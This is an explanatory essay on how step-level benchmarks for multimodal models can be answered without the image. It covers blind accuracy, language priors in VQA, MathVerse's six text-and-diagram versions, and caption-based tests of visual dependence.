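# Making step-level benchmarks for multimodal reasoning depend on the image

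## Why a visual question may not test vision

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as input along with text. Most use an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into numerical vectors, and feed those vectors to the language model together with the words. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An item is one question with its image, its correct answer and any answer options. If the wording of an item is enough to find the answer, a correct response doesn't show that the model can read the image, although people usually take a high score on a visual benchmark to mean that it can. The simplest check is to ask again without the image. The share of items that a model still gets right is its blind accuracy.

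Models can answer many visual questions correctly without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions from the validation set of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions in 30 subjects, without their images. It answered 52.3% correctly, while random choice scores about 22% on the whole validation set. The problem persists with newer models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten domains, and for 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models found the right answer without the image. The average model's accuracy without images was lower, since the 46.1% counts every question that any of the five got right. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

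Some question sets depend almost entirely on their images. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, drew 540 images with their original questions from 21 public benchmarks. Six small open-weight models answered 40 to 69% of these questions with the image and only 5 to 9% without it. A score obtained with the image does not show whether a question set depends on its images, because it combines correct answers that came from the image with correct answers the model could have given without it. The written response may not show this either, since some models describe images they were not given, an effect that *MIRAGE* (2026) measures.

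### Why people grade steps

Multimodal models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is a sequence of statements, such as an observation about the figure, a theorem or a calculation, that leads from the question to the answer. A step-level benchmark scores these statements as well as the final answer. *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (Cho, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes an older form of this test, in which a solution counts only if its steps exactly match the reference steps. Newer benchmarks allow more variation in the steps, and many use another language model for grading.

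One reason to look at steps is that wrong answers differ in quality. If only the final answer is graded, a solver who reads the figure correctly, picks the right theorem and gets the last subtraction wrong receives the same zero as one who understood nothing. The other reason is that incorrect reasoning can lead to a right answer. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) graded solutions to visual maths problems by GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model. On the version of the problems with the fullest text, 15.3% of the solutions reached the correct final answer through partly or entirely incorrect reasoning.

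*Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) includes a question about which of three pictured Xbox consoles is smallest. LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly picks the middle console, but in the same response it writes that the middle console is larger than the others. Answer-only grading gives this response full marks. The paper's benchmark, CRYSTAL, compares the model's steps with reference steps and gives the same response 0.15 out of 1. CRYSTAL has 6,372 questions, with an average of 11.6 reference steps each.

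Still, anyone can catch that contradiction without looking at the consoles. Step grading exposes errors in reasoning about a picture, but only some of those errors come from failing to see it.

### How an item gives its answer away

In one simple geometry problem, line c crosses parallel lines a and b, angle 1 is 50 degrees, and the task is to find angle 2. A diagram shows where the two angles are. If they lie between the parallel lines on the same side of c, they add up to 180 degrees, so angle 2 is 130 degrees. If they are in corresponding positions, for instance each above its parallel line and to the right of c, they are equal, so angle 2 is 50 degrees. The text fits both diagrams, so the problem can't be solved without seeing which one is given.

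Even here, a solver who can't see the image but knows school geometry can guess the right answer half the time. Line c makes eight angles with the two parallel lines, and each is either 50 or 130 degrees. Very little further information would make the image unnecessary.

**The text repeats the diagram.** If the question adds that angles 1 and 2 lie between the parallels on the same side of c, a solver can get the answer, 130, without the diagram. Information in the question text that the image already shows is called textual redundancy. It is common in geometry, where problem writers often describe the figure in full. Zhang and colleagues found it in the visual maths benchmarks they examined, and Cho and colleagues report that many geometry benchmarks still contain problems solvable from the text alone. In the extreme case, the question contains its own answer. *Are We on the Right Way for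 Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) quotes a benchmark item that reads "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?"

**World knowledge suffices.** The same paper quotes an item that asks for the capital of Nebraska, which can be answered without the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a revision of MMMU, gives a less obvious example. The item shows a political cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, identified the Grange as a nineteenth-century farmers' organisation and chose "Western farmers". If such knowledge explains success without images, larger language models should score higher without them, and Brown and colleagues found that they do on MMMU.

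**The options can reveal the answer.** Another MMMU item asks for the labels of five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure. Each of the four options assigns the stages to the letters A to E in a different order. If the letters follow the sequence of infection, only one option is biologically possible. Llama-3-70B wrote that it did not see the image, then picked the right option. In the parallel-lines problem, a solver without the image who has narrowed the answer to 50 or 130 can choose 130, because the options are 40, 70, 110 and 130. Yue and colleagues responded to this weakness by raising the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. But GPT-4o had the images in both conditions, so the drop reflects both fewer lucky guesses and more tempting wrong answers.

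**The model memorised the item.** Benchmark questions circulate on the internet and in training sets, so a model may simply recall an answer from training. This is hard to prove from the outside, but *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* offers indirect evidence by comparing a multimodal model, without images, to the language model inside it. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. The paper attributes the 17.9-point gap to test items that leaked into the multimodal training data. Some of the gap probably comes from refusals and badly formatted answers, because Mixtral alone rose to 35.1% when the prompt included two worked examples, which reduce both problems. That leaves 8.5 points for leakage or anything else that multimodal training teaches. Leakage is clearly possible in geometry, where more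 than half of the problems in MathVerse (1,376 of 2,612) come from older datasets. Cho and colleagues count MathVerse among the benchmarks that leak.

### Language priors in the 2010s

Researchers in visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about photographs, encountered these problems well before multimodal language models existed. Their standard dataset, VQA, appeared in 2015 with about 204,000 images and 614,000 questions. Its questions had strong language priors, meaning that the wording alone made one answer much more likely than the others. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was correct 87% of the time. The people who wrote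 the questions could see the picture, and they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it was there.

The distribution of answers given the question, P(A|Q), has to be spread out so that the image helps determine the answer. Balancing the answers over the whole dataset would not have ensured this, because "yes" and "no" can be equally common overall while "yes" is right for 98% of the questions that start "Is there a clock", as it was in VQA.

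*Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, adding for nearly every question a closely related scene with the opposite answer. Photographs are harder to alter, so for VQA v2 Goyal and colleagues searched for existing images instead. Each worker saw a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A text-only model must give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong.

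The method worked in part. A model that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original data and 41.4% on the balanced data. Retrained on the full balanced set, it scored 43.0%, while the best model with images scored 59.1%. The advantage of seeing the image grew from about 12 points to about 16, but a model without images could still get most of the score. Workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions. Some questions are hard to pair because few photographs show a different answer, such as a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new image had the same answer as the old one.

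Regularities in the answers to older benchmarks tend to recur in newer ones. In VSI-Bench, a recent benchmark of spatial questions about videos, Brown and colleagues found that "2" is the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions.

Training may not stop a model from answering without the image, either. According to the analysis in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, a model that ignores the image can come close to the lowest possible loss on the standard training objective, and more data of the same kind will not separate it from one that uses the image. This argument must be weaker in domains where the image adds 77 points of accuracy, but it makes the persistence of blind answering across so many generations of models less surprising.

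### An item that needs the image, and a step that needs it

Everything so far concerns whole items. Step-level benchmarks raise a further question that is easy to confuse with it. Here is a full solution to the parallel-lines problem, for the diagram in which the answer is 130:

1. Lines a and b are parallel, and angle 1 is 50 degrees.
2. Angles 1 and 2 lie between the parallels on the same side of c.
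3. Angles between two parallels on the same side of a crossing line add up to 180 degrees.
4. Angle 2 is 180 − 50 = 130 degrees.

The item cannot be answered without the image, because the text alone allows both 50 and 130. But only step 2 takes new information from the image, so it is an image-reading step. Step 4 is an image-derived step because it depends on the image only through what step 2 states, and anyone who accepts the first three steps can check it without looking at the image. Steps 1 and 3 are text-only steps, because one copies the question and the other states a theorem.

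Whether an item needs the image is therefore a separate question from whether a particular graded step does. If the item needs the image, a complete written solution must take something from the image at some point, but this doesn't tell us how many steps do so. A step can also need the image when the item does not. In the version of the problem whose text gives the positions of the angles, a model may still write that line c slopes upward to the right. Checking that statement requires the diagram, even though finding the answer does not.

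The imbalance in the four-step solution also appears outside geometry. *MM-ContextFold* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied about 10,000 runs of search agents, models that answer a question about a picture by searching the web over many steps. A labelling model sorted the steps by how they used the image, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 93.5% of a sample of 500 steps. It judged that 95.2% of first steps brought in new visual information, while most later steps relied on what earlier ones had already put into words. Removing the image at the start lowered accuracy by 25.2 points, but removing it from the fourth step onward had almost no effect. The proportions may not carry over to maths problems, because these agents collect much of their evidence from web pages, but the runs show that a task can depend heavily on its image even when most of its steps do not.

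A benchmark designer can directly check whether a step depends on the image. The validation prompt in *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) requires each sub-question to be impossible to answer without analysing the image and to be a necessary step toward solving the original problem.

The two common remedies, rewriting and filtering, work on the item as a whole. MathVerse rewrites the question text to remove what the diagram already shows, so that a solver has to get it from the diagram. The benchmark MMStar and its successors filter out items that models answer correctly without the image.

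## Removing from the text what the diagram shows: MathVerse

Before building MathVerse, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot on 120 problems, 40 each from GeoQA (a geometry benchmark), MathVista (which covers mathematics with many kinds of pictures) and MMMU. Six multimodal models tried every problem in three forms: the original, a copy without the sentences that repeat the diagram, and a copy without the diagram. Most models did much worse without the redundant sentences, in some cases worse than with the full text and no diagram, so they were getting more from the text's description of the diagram than from the diagram itself.

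With only 120 problems, though, an accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The pilot also tested only models, so accuracy may have dropped partly because some problems no longer had a definite answer once the sentences were removed. MathVerse repeats the experiment on a much larger scale and includes human solvers.

### Three kinds of text, six versions

MathVerse has 2,612 high-school-level problems, of which 1,746 are in plane geometry, 332 in solid geometry and 534 on functions and their graphs. About 62% are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a value or an expression. Twelve annotators, all students with a strong background in science, sorted the text of each problem into three kinds.

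Descriptive information (DI) is what is immediately visible in the diagram, such as which shapes it contains and how they are arranged. An implicit property (IP) is also visible but takes a closer look, for instance that two lines are parallel, two triangles are congruent or a function is periodic. An essential condition (EC) is a measurement or formula that the solver needs and can't get from the bare drawing, such as an angle of 45 degrees or f(x) = x² + 3.

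The parallel-lines problem can contain all three. That line c crosses lines a and b, and that angles 1 and 2 lie between a and b on the same side of c, is descriptive information. That a and b are parallel is an implicit property, and the 50 degrees is an essential condition. With Q for the question itself, including any answer options, the six versions look like this:

| Version | Text | Image | Text of the parallel-lines problem |
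|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | DI + IP + EC + Q | diagram | Line c crosses lines a and b. Angles 1 and 2 lie between a and b, on the same side of c. Line a is parallel to line b. Angle 1 is 50 degrees. Find angle 2. |
| Text-only | DI + IP + EC + Q | none | The same as in Text-dominant |
| Text-lite | IP + EC + Q | diagram | Line a is parallel to line b. Angle 1 is 50 degrees. Find angle 2. |
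| Vision-intensive | EC + Q | diagram | Angle 1 is 50 degrees. Find angle 2. |
| Vision-dominant | IP + Q | diagram + EC | Line a is parallel to line b. Find angle 2. |
| Vision-only | none | diagram + EC + IP + Q | None |

In the Vision-dominant version, the drawing has "50°" written at angle 1. In the Vision-only version, the image also contains the question and the sentence about the parallel lines, and the model's text input is just a standard instruction to answer the question in the image.

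A solver of the Text-dominant version needs nothing from the image. In the Text-lite version, the solver needs the image for the positions of the two angles. In the Vision-intensive version, the solver needs it for those positions and the fact that the lines are parallel. In the Vision-dominant version, the solver needs it for the positions and the 50-degree value.

Whether a fact counts as descriptive or essential depends partly on the diagram. In the *Supplementary Material* to MathVerse, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show a problem about the longest straw that fits into a can 13 cm high with a radius of 3 cm. Both numbers are measurements, but the Text-lite version drops the height and keeps the radius, presumably because the diagram already gives the height.

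Sometimes the annotators had to add text before they could remove any. One original question stated only that angle AGC is 60 degrees and asked for angle BGE. The annotators added that CE and AB are diameters of the circle and that angle AGD is a right angle, because otherwise the Text-dominant version would have had almost no text to remove. In other problems the diagram already contained every measurement, and they moved some of these into the text. The Text-dominant version therefore sometimes differs from the published problem. Comparing it with Text-lite shows how removing redundant text affects a model's performance, but not how much redundant text the older benchmarks contain.

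### What each comparison isolates

Text-dominant and Text-only have the same text, so the difference in accuracy between them shows how much the diagram helps when the text is fullest. Text-dominant and Text-lite have the same diagram, so the difference between them shows how much the redundant sentences help. Zhang and colleagues also compare Text-lite with Text-only. In Text-lite, only the diagram gives the layout of the figure, and in Text-only, only the text does, so a model that does better on Text-only is probably better at reading about a figure than at looking at one.

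The remaining versions build on Text-lite. Vision-intensive removes the implicit properties from the text, which tests whether the model can see relations such as parallelism. Vision-dominant keeps the implicit properties in the text and moves the measurements into the diagram, where the model has to read each number and match it to the right angle or side. Vision-only contains the same information as Vision-dominant but prints the text inside the image.

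Despite their names, Vision-intensive and Vision-dominant don't fit on a single scale from text to vision, because Vision-intensive keeps the measurements in the text and Vision-dominant keeps the relations. Vision-dominant moves the measurements it takes out of the text, such as "50°", into the drawing, so the problem stays solvable. Vision-intensive deletes the statement that a and b are parallel, so the problem stays solvable only if the drawing already establishes that fact.

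### Accuracy in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested models and ten college students on a random subset of 788 problems. Random guessing scores 12.4%. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for GPT-4V, the students, and GPT-4, which took only text.

| Version | GPT-4V | GPT-4 (text only) | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 54.7 | – | 71.2 |
| Text-only | 48.7 | 46.5 | 41.7 |
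| Text-lite | 41.4 | 20.7 | 70.9 |
| Vision-intensive | 34.9 | – | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | 34.4 | – | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | 31.6 | – | 66.7 |

Removing the redundant sentences lowered the students' accuracy by only 0.3 points, while removing the diagram lowered it by 29.5. GPT-4V showed the reverse pattern, losing 13.3 points without the sentences and only 6.0 without the diagram. This is the clearest result in MathVerse, and it agrees with the pilot.

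The preprint gives two values for GPT-4V on Text-only, 48.7 in the table and 41.1 in the prose. The correct value is almost certainly 48.7, which also appears in the table of the later conference version and on the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues maintain. In the prose, they also conclude that GPT-4V beat the students' score of 41.7, which would be false if it had scored 41.1.

Without the diagram, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2 gained more than five points in the step score, which combines the intermediate steps with the final answer, but their final-answer accuracy fell by 1.8 and 5.8 points. The preprint's abstract incorrectly describes the step-score gains as gains in accuracy. In the conference version, the accuracy of Math-LLaVA, a model trained for visual mathematics, did rise without the diagram, from 21.2% on Text-dominant to 35.7% on Text-only. Zhang and colleagues think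 that such models misread the diagram, which spoils reasoning that would otherwise have been correct.

Given only the text of the Text-lite version, GPT-4 got 20.7% right, less than half of its score on the full text. GPT-4V, which also had the diagram, got 41.4%. Its lead over GPT-4 grew from 8.2 points on the full text to 20.7 points on the shortened text. The two models may differ in more than their access to images, but the gap widened enough to suggest that removing descriptive information makes the items depend more on their diagrams.

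Removing this information from the text doesn't make the problems depend completely on their diagrams, since 20.7% accuracy is still above the 12.4% expected from guessing. As in the parallel-lines problem, a solver without the image can sometimes narrow down the answer and guess. Zhang and colleagues did not test the text-only models on the Vision-intensive text, so accuracy on that version without the image is unknown.

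### Diagrams that do not settle the answer

Zhang and colleagues define implicit properties as facts that a solver with good enough vision could, in theory, extract from the diagram alone. Many diagrams don't allow this. If line b is drawn one degree off parallel, hardly any reader will notice, but angle 2 is then 129 or 131 degrees. However good its vision, a solver can't rule this out just because the two lines look parallel.

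Geometry problems usually avoid this by dividing the information between the diagram and the text. According to Cho and colleagues, the diagram shows the spatial relationships and the text states the properties. The Vision-intensive version deletes the statements that this convention puts in the text.

One problem in the supplement has both a good deletion and a bad one. In the original, ABC is a right triangle in which angle A is 90 degrees, AC is 3 and AB is 4, and the solver must find sin B. In the Text-lite version, ABC is still a right triangle, but the text doesn't specify which angle is 90 degrees. If it is angle A, BC is 5 and sin B is 3/5. If it is angle C, AB is the hypotenuse and sin B is 3/4. The solver now needs the diagram to see which angle it is, as the designers intended.

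The Vision-intensive version also drops the words "right triangle". Unless the diagram marks the right angle, the solver has to assume it. If that angle were 88 degrees, sin B would be about 0.61, and if it were 92 degrees, about 0.59.

This rarely changes the answer to a multiple-choice problem, because a solver can pick the option that best matches the drawing. In a free-form problem, the solver has to guess that the author meant a round number. This causes more trouble for step grading, because a model that writes "angle A is 90 degrees" has made a sensible assumption that a step judge can't confirm from the picture.

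The students' results suggest that such items are common enough to matter. Their accuracy fell from 70.9% on Text-lite to 61.4% on Vision-intensive, by far their largest loss on any version that includes the diagram. Moving the measurements into the drawing lowered their accuracy by only 2.6 points. But each student saw only one version, so that nobody could carry information over from another. With ten students and six versions, at least two of the scores must come from a single person, so part of the 9.5-point drop may reflect differences between students. Still, the Vision-intensive score stands out, because the scores on the other four versions with a diagram all lie within 4.5 points of one another. The students also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have made it harder to work with uncertain figures.

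If the diagrams don't settle the implicit properties, the models' results on Vision-intensive are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues call the drop from Text-lite negligible for most models on Vision-intensive but notable on Vision-dominant. They conclude that models see spatial relations fairly well and have more trouble with measurements in the diagram. The final-answer accuracies of the stronger models barely support this. GPT-4V lost 6.5 points on Vision-intensive and 7.0 on Vision-dominant, and Qwen-VL-Max lost 2.0 on both. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because a model can lose points on Vision-intensive either because it fails to see a relation or because it doesn't assume one that the diagram leaves open.

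Text-only has the opposite problem, since the text can leave out something the diagram shows. Zhang and colleagues write out one item in all six versions. In it, AB and CD are diameters of circle O, chord DE is parallel to AB, arc DE is 50 degrees, and the task is to find angle BOC. The correct answer is 115 degrees, which requires D to be at the end of the chord nearer to B. But even the fullest text also allows D to be at the end nearer to A, which would make the angle 65 degrees. This may be one reason why the students did so badly without diagrams. It also means that the 6.0 points GPT-4V lost on Text-only don't measure only the benefit of seeing the same information twice.

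*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a competing geometry benchmark, raises the same objection. According to the paper, the text in MathVerse is often too incomplete to test pure reasoning, and the designers did not explicitly control how much the question and the diagram overlap. The paper adds that models may already be familiar with collected diagrams, unlike newly made ones.

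Standard geometric notation, such as small arrows on parallel lines, a square in a right angle, and matching ticks on equal sides, would fix many of the Vision-intensive items. These marks would move the implicit property from the text into the image instead of deleting it. The item would then test whether the model can read the marks, a different skill from judging by eye whether two lines look parallel, but it would at least have a definite answer.

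### Reading a diagram and reading print

The Vision-only version has no such gap, because the image contains the relations and the measurements in writing. But a model has to recognise the printed words before it can start on the problem, so a low score may come from poor text recognition.

The Vision-dominant version has the same information but with the question typed, so we can estimate this effect by comparing it with the Vision-only version. GPT-4V scored 2.8 points lower on Vision-only and the students 1.6 points lower, differences close to the noise level for 788 problems. The print could matter much more for smaller models. MAVIS-7B, the best open model in the conference version of the paper, fell from 24.9% to 14.6%. The Vision-only score alone would make it look far worse at understanding diagrams than the Vision-dominant score does.

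*SciVerse* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark for physics, chemistry and biology, shows a similar pattern. It has five versions of each of its 1,147 problems. Three keep the conditions in the text and vary the amount of scientific background: none, the name of the relevant law, or a full explanation of it. The other two move content into the image. In Vision-rich, annotators write most of the conditions on the diagram, such as how long a box slides down a slope, and leave only the core question as text. In Vision-only, they put the question in the image too.

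GPT-4o scored 55.2% with the conditions in the text and no added background, 54.4% on Vision-rich and 50.2% on Vision-only. Moving the conditions into the diagram lowered its score by 0.8 points, and printing the question there lowered it by another 4.2. GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost exactly 0.8 points in the first step and between 3.8 and 4.0 in the second. An identical drop across four separately tested models is surprising, so the small differences in this table should be treated with some caution. The larger drop on Vision-only fits the idea that reading text printed in the image is a separate difficulty.

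SciVerse largely avoids underdetermined diagrams because it moves the conditions instead of deleting them. But all five versions include the diagram, so none measures blind accuracy. This is a serious omission because some of the questions come from MMMU, where blind accuracy is high.

### Sorting problems instead of rewriting them

*SeePhys* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a physics benchmark that runs from middle school to PhD qualifying exams, leaves the question text unchanged. Instead, physics experts divided 2,000 problems into two groups. In the vision-essential group, 75% of the total, the diagram contains information needed to solve the problem, such as the structure of a circuit or the value of a key variable. In the vision-optional group, the text covers everything important and the diagram only illustrates it.

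This avoids the risk of deleting something that the diagram doesn't establish, but it means the two groups contain different problems. A model might do worse on the vision-essential group because it reads diagrams poorly, or because problems with complicated diagrams also involve harder physics. MathVerse doesn't have this difficulty because it compares versions of the same problem.

Xiang and colleagues partly make up for this by running each group in four settings: with text and diagram, with text and a written caption in place of the diagram, with text alone, and with everything in a single image. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the captions, which describe the geometric features and numbers in each diagram. The captions let DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can't take images, solve 42.2% of the problems, even though three quarters of the problems need the diagram. GPT-4o, which can take images,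 solved 21.9%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 54.9%.

The same trick works on MathVerse. The winning entry in a competition based on SeePhys, described in *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (2025), adds a captioning model in front of the solver. With captions by OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.2% on the Vision-only version, higher than o3 itself scored from captions without the images. Captions also helped multimodal models that kept the image, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5, on both Vision-only and Vision-intensive. So even on the most visual version of MathVerse, the solver doesn't need to have the image if another model captions it.

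PhyX, another physics benchmark, also comes in versions with different amounts of text. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 1,000 PhyX items with the full text, 440 with simplified descriptions and 1,000 with the question inside the image. Because the simplified set is less than half the size of the others, its average accuracy isn't directly comparable with theirs. For MathVerse, the same study uses 436 multiple-choice items in each of the five versions with a diagram, which makes their accuracies easier to compare.

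### Has the gap closed?

GPT-4V scored 23.1 points lower on Vision-only than on Text-dominant, while the students scored 4.5 points lower. Newer models do much better on Vision-only, scoring far above the students' 66.7%. Wizwand's *Mathematical Visual Question Answering on MathVerse Vision-Only (testmini)*, a compilation of published results from May 2026, lists Gemini 3 Flash at 87.5%, and at 91% with a method called Draw2Think. A second Wizwand list has Gemini 3 Pro at 85.9%. In October 2026, LLM Reference, another benchmark-score site, listed ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro at 89.7%.

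None of the lists gives a Text-dominant score for the same models, so the size of the gap is unknown. But no model can score more than 100%, so Gemini 3 Flash can be at most 12.5 points better on Text-dominant than on Vision-only, and Seed2.1-Pro at most 10.3. For the best models, the gap has therefore shrunk to about half of GPT-4V's or less. The difference in errors could still be substantial. If Gemini 3 Flash scored 95% on Text-dominant, it would make two and a half times as many mistakes on Vision-only. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, because the problems have been public since 2024.

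Small open models are still well behind. Wizwand lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 44.1% on Vision-only and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B at 38.3%, though the two scores may not have been measured under the same conditions.

*SpatialMath* (2026) introduces MathVerse-Plus, a geometry-only extension that adds structured descriptions and worked steps to the five MathVerse versions with a diagram. Its scores are the most recent that cover several versions. The best results listed on Wizwand are 53% on Text-dominant, 41% on Vision-dominant and 31% on Vision-only. The 22-point gap between Text-dominant and Vision-only is almost as large as GPT-4V's. But the test set has only about 100 items per version, and the top scores may come from different models, so the gap is weak evidence about any single model.

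The comparisons are missing partly because of how people now run and report the benchmark. The newest entry on the MathVerse leaderboard, VL-Rethinker-72B from April 2025, has an overall accuracy of 61.7% and no scores by version. The annotators created the versions to reveal differences in accuracy, which an overall average hides. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, reports each version separately but includes only the five with a diagram. Its results show how accuracy changes as information moves from the text into the image, but not how the model would have scored on the full text without a diagram.

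## Needing the image and testing vision are different things

A word problem that has no diagram can be given to a model only as a photograph of its text. Removing the photograph then removes the question, so blind accuracy falls to the level of guessing. By that measure the item depends completely on its image, but the only visual skill it requires is reading print.

The parallel-lines problem requires a little more, but a text-only model can solve it once someone has described the positions of the two angles. An item is caption-sufficient if a text-only solver can answer it from a description of the image by a captioner who hasn't seen the question. The captioner must not see the question because they could then put the answer in the caption.

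An item that can be solved from a caption alone can still test vision, because the captioner has to see details such as where the angles are in a diagram. But all of the visual work can be done before the reasoning starts, and the answer depends only on features that a captioner would mention without being asked. The item tests vision more when that caption is harder to write.

### The same problem as text and as a picture

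In *CrossMath*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present each problem as text, as an image, and as both, with the same relevant information in each version. They conclude that models reason less well from images than from text. If a model solves the text version but fails the image version, the problem isn't too hard for it, so it must have misread the image or reasoned badly from it. If the model does worse with both than with text alone, the image is hurting its performance, since the text already contains all the relevant information. The images come in four styles: the original, one without a border, one on a beige background, and one with a different font and colours. A model that reads the content reliably should score about the same on all four.

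CrossMath's design only works if text can hold everything relevant in the image, so every problem in it can be solved from text alone. The benchmark can measure how well a model gets information out of a picture, but it has to leave out pictures whose relevant content text can't fully describe.

Like MathVerse's Vision-only version, MMMU-Pro's Vision setting puts each problem entirely in one image, but with college-level questions. Each image is a screenshot or photo of the question, the ten options and the original picture. Annotators captured the images by hand from a simulated display and varied the backgrounds, fonts and font sizes. The Standard setting has the same 1,730 questions in typed form.

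In 2024, GPT-4o scored 54.0% on Standard and 49.7% on Vision, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55.0% and 48.0%. Some open models dropped much more. LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell from 38.0% to 24.0%, and VILA-1.5-40B fell from 35.9% to 14.1%, close to the 12.4% for random choice. Yue and colleagues published identical human scores for the two settings, but they assumed this rather than testing it.

The two settings differ only in where the text appears, so the drop is weak evidence of how well a model understands the picture. Poor text recognition doesn't fully explain the drop. When Yue and colleagues had the models copy out the printed text, LLaVA-OneVision-72B reproduced it with 87.8% similarity and InternVL2-Llama3-76B with 88.1%, but LLaVA-OneVision lost 14.0 points in the Vision setting and InternVL2 lost 3.9. Telling models to extract the text before solving the problem changed accuracy by at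 most 3.2 points. The similarity measure is crude, though, because it counts character edits, so one misread digit barely lowers the score but can lead to a wrong answer.

### The Vision-Stripping Test

*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, leaves the item alone and varies how information from the image reaches the solver. The solver is always Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model. It gets the question, the options and one of six kinds of evidence:

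1. No image evidence.
2. Plain OCR (optical character recognition), which is the text that a recognition program finds in the image, in reading order.
3. Structured extraction, in which specialised programs add the layout, tables, formulas and some visual measurements.
4. A general caption, which the small multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes without seeing the question.
5. A question-guided caption. The same multimodal model now sees the question and options, but its instructions forbid it to choose or compare options.
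6. Evidence gathered with tools. The multimodal model picks a tool, looks at the result and decides whether to use another, for up to three rounds, and the solver gets a compact record of the findings.

As a reference, Qwen2.5-VL-3B also answers the questions directly from the image. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Evidence | MMMU | MMMU-Pro Standard | MMMU-Pro Vision |
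|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 (42–51) | 31.0 (23–41) | 21.0 (14–30) |
| Plain OCR | 44.0 (38–50) | 32.0 (24–42) | 21.0 (14–30) |
| Structured extraction | 50.2 (46–55) | 39.0 (30–49) | 31.0 (23–41) |
| General caption | 55.4 (51–60) | 40.0 (31–50) | 34.0 (25–44) |
| Question-guided caption | 51.1 (44–58) | 42.0 (33–52) | 29.0 (21–39) |
| Gathered with tools | 63.0 (53–72) | 47.0 (38–57) | 45.0 (36–55) |
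| Direct answer from the image | 48.3 (44–53) | 25.8 (20–32) | 24.6 (19–31) |

On all three sets, a general caption from a very small model raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points compared with no evidence, while plain OCR added almost nothing. Tools gave the highest score on every set. Showing the captioner the question raised accuracy on one set and lowered it on two, but those differences are well within the noise.

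The samples are small, and their exact sizes are unclear. The appendix lists 200 items for each MMMU-Pro setting, but the widths of the confidence intervals for the six kinds of evidence suggest about 100. On MMMU, the widths suggest 500 items for no evidence and for the general caption, but only 100 for tools. The 17-point gain from tools therefore seems to be based on partly different sets of items.

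The paper describes the 21% in the Vision column as answers from the question and options alone, so the solver apparently received the question as text. But the Vision setting is meant to put the question in the image. If the solver had the question as text in both settings, its blind scores of 31% and 21% measure the same thing on different samples, and the ten-point difference is chance.

Most of the gap between the captions and the last row could come from model size and reasoning length, rather than from any advantage of captions over the image. Qwen3-8B is larger than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and it wrote thousands of tokens (word pieces) of reasoning per item, while the direct answers averaged five tokens. Even with no image evidence, Qwen3-8B scored higher on MMMU-Pro Standard than Qwen2.5-VL-3B did with the image.

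The paper tries to get around this by assigning each item to the first kind of evidence, in the order listed, that leads to a correct answer. On MMMU-Pro Vision, 10% of items were first solved with tools and 31% were never solved. On MMMU, no items were first solved with tools. These shares don't quite isolate what the image evidence contributes, because each new kind of evidence also gives the solver another attempt. The paper says they do isolate it, because the solver never changes. On MMMU-Pro Standard, however, plain OCR "first solved" 9% of the items while total accuracy rose by only one point, so about 8% must have gone from right to wrong. With ten options, six independent random guesses would include the right answer 47% of the time.

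### Pictures that resist description

To find out how much a caption leaves out, the same model should reason in both conditions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMapBench*, do this with GPT-4.1. Their benchmark has 2,096 questions about 1,603 maps, from transit plans to fantasy worlds, which they chose because a map's layout and symbols are hard to put into words. GPT-4.1 first answers from the image. Then it describes each image without seeing the question, up to a length limit, and answers from the description alone. The Visual Dependency Index is the share of accuracy lost:

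VDI = (accuracy with image − accuracy with description) / accuracy with image

An index of 0 means that the description works as well as the image, and 1 means that it is useless.

| Benchmark | Limit of 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.917 | 0.526 | 0.093 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.904 | 0.578 | 0.117 |
| MathVista | 0.882 | 0.347 | 0.051 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 0.517 | 0.241 | 0.049 |
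| OmniMapBench | 0.556 | 0.520 | 0.338 |

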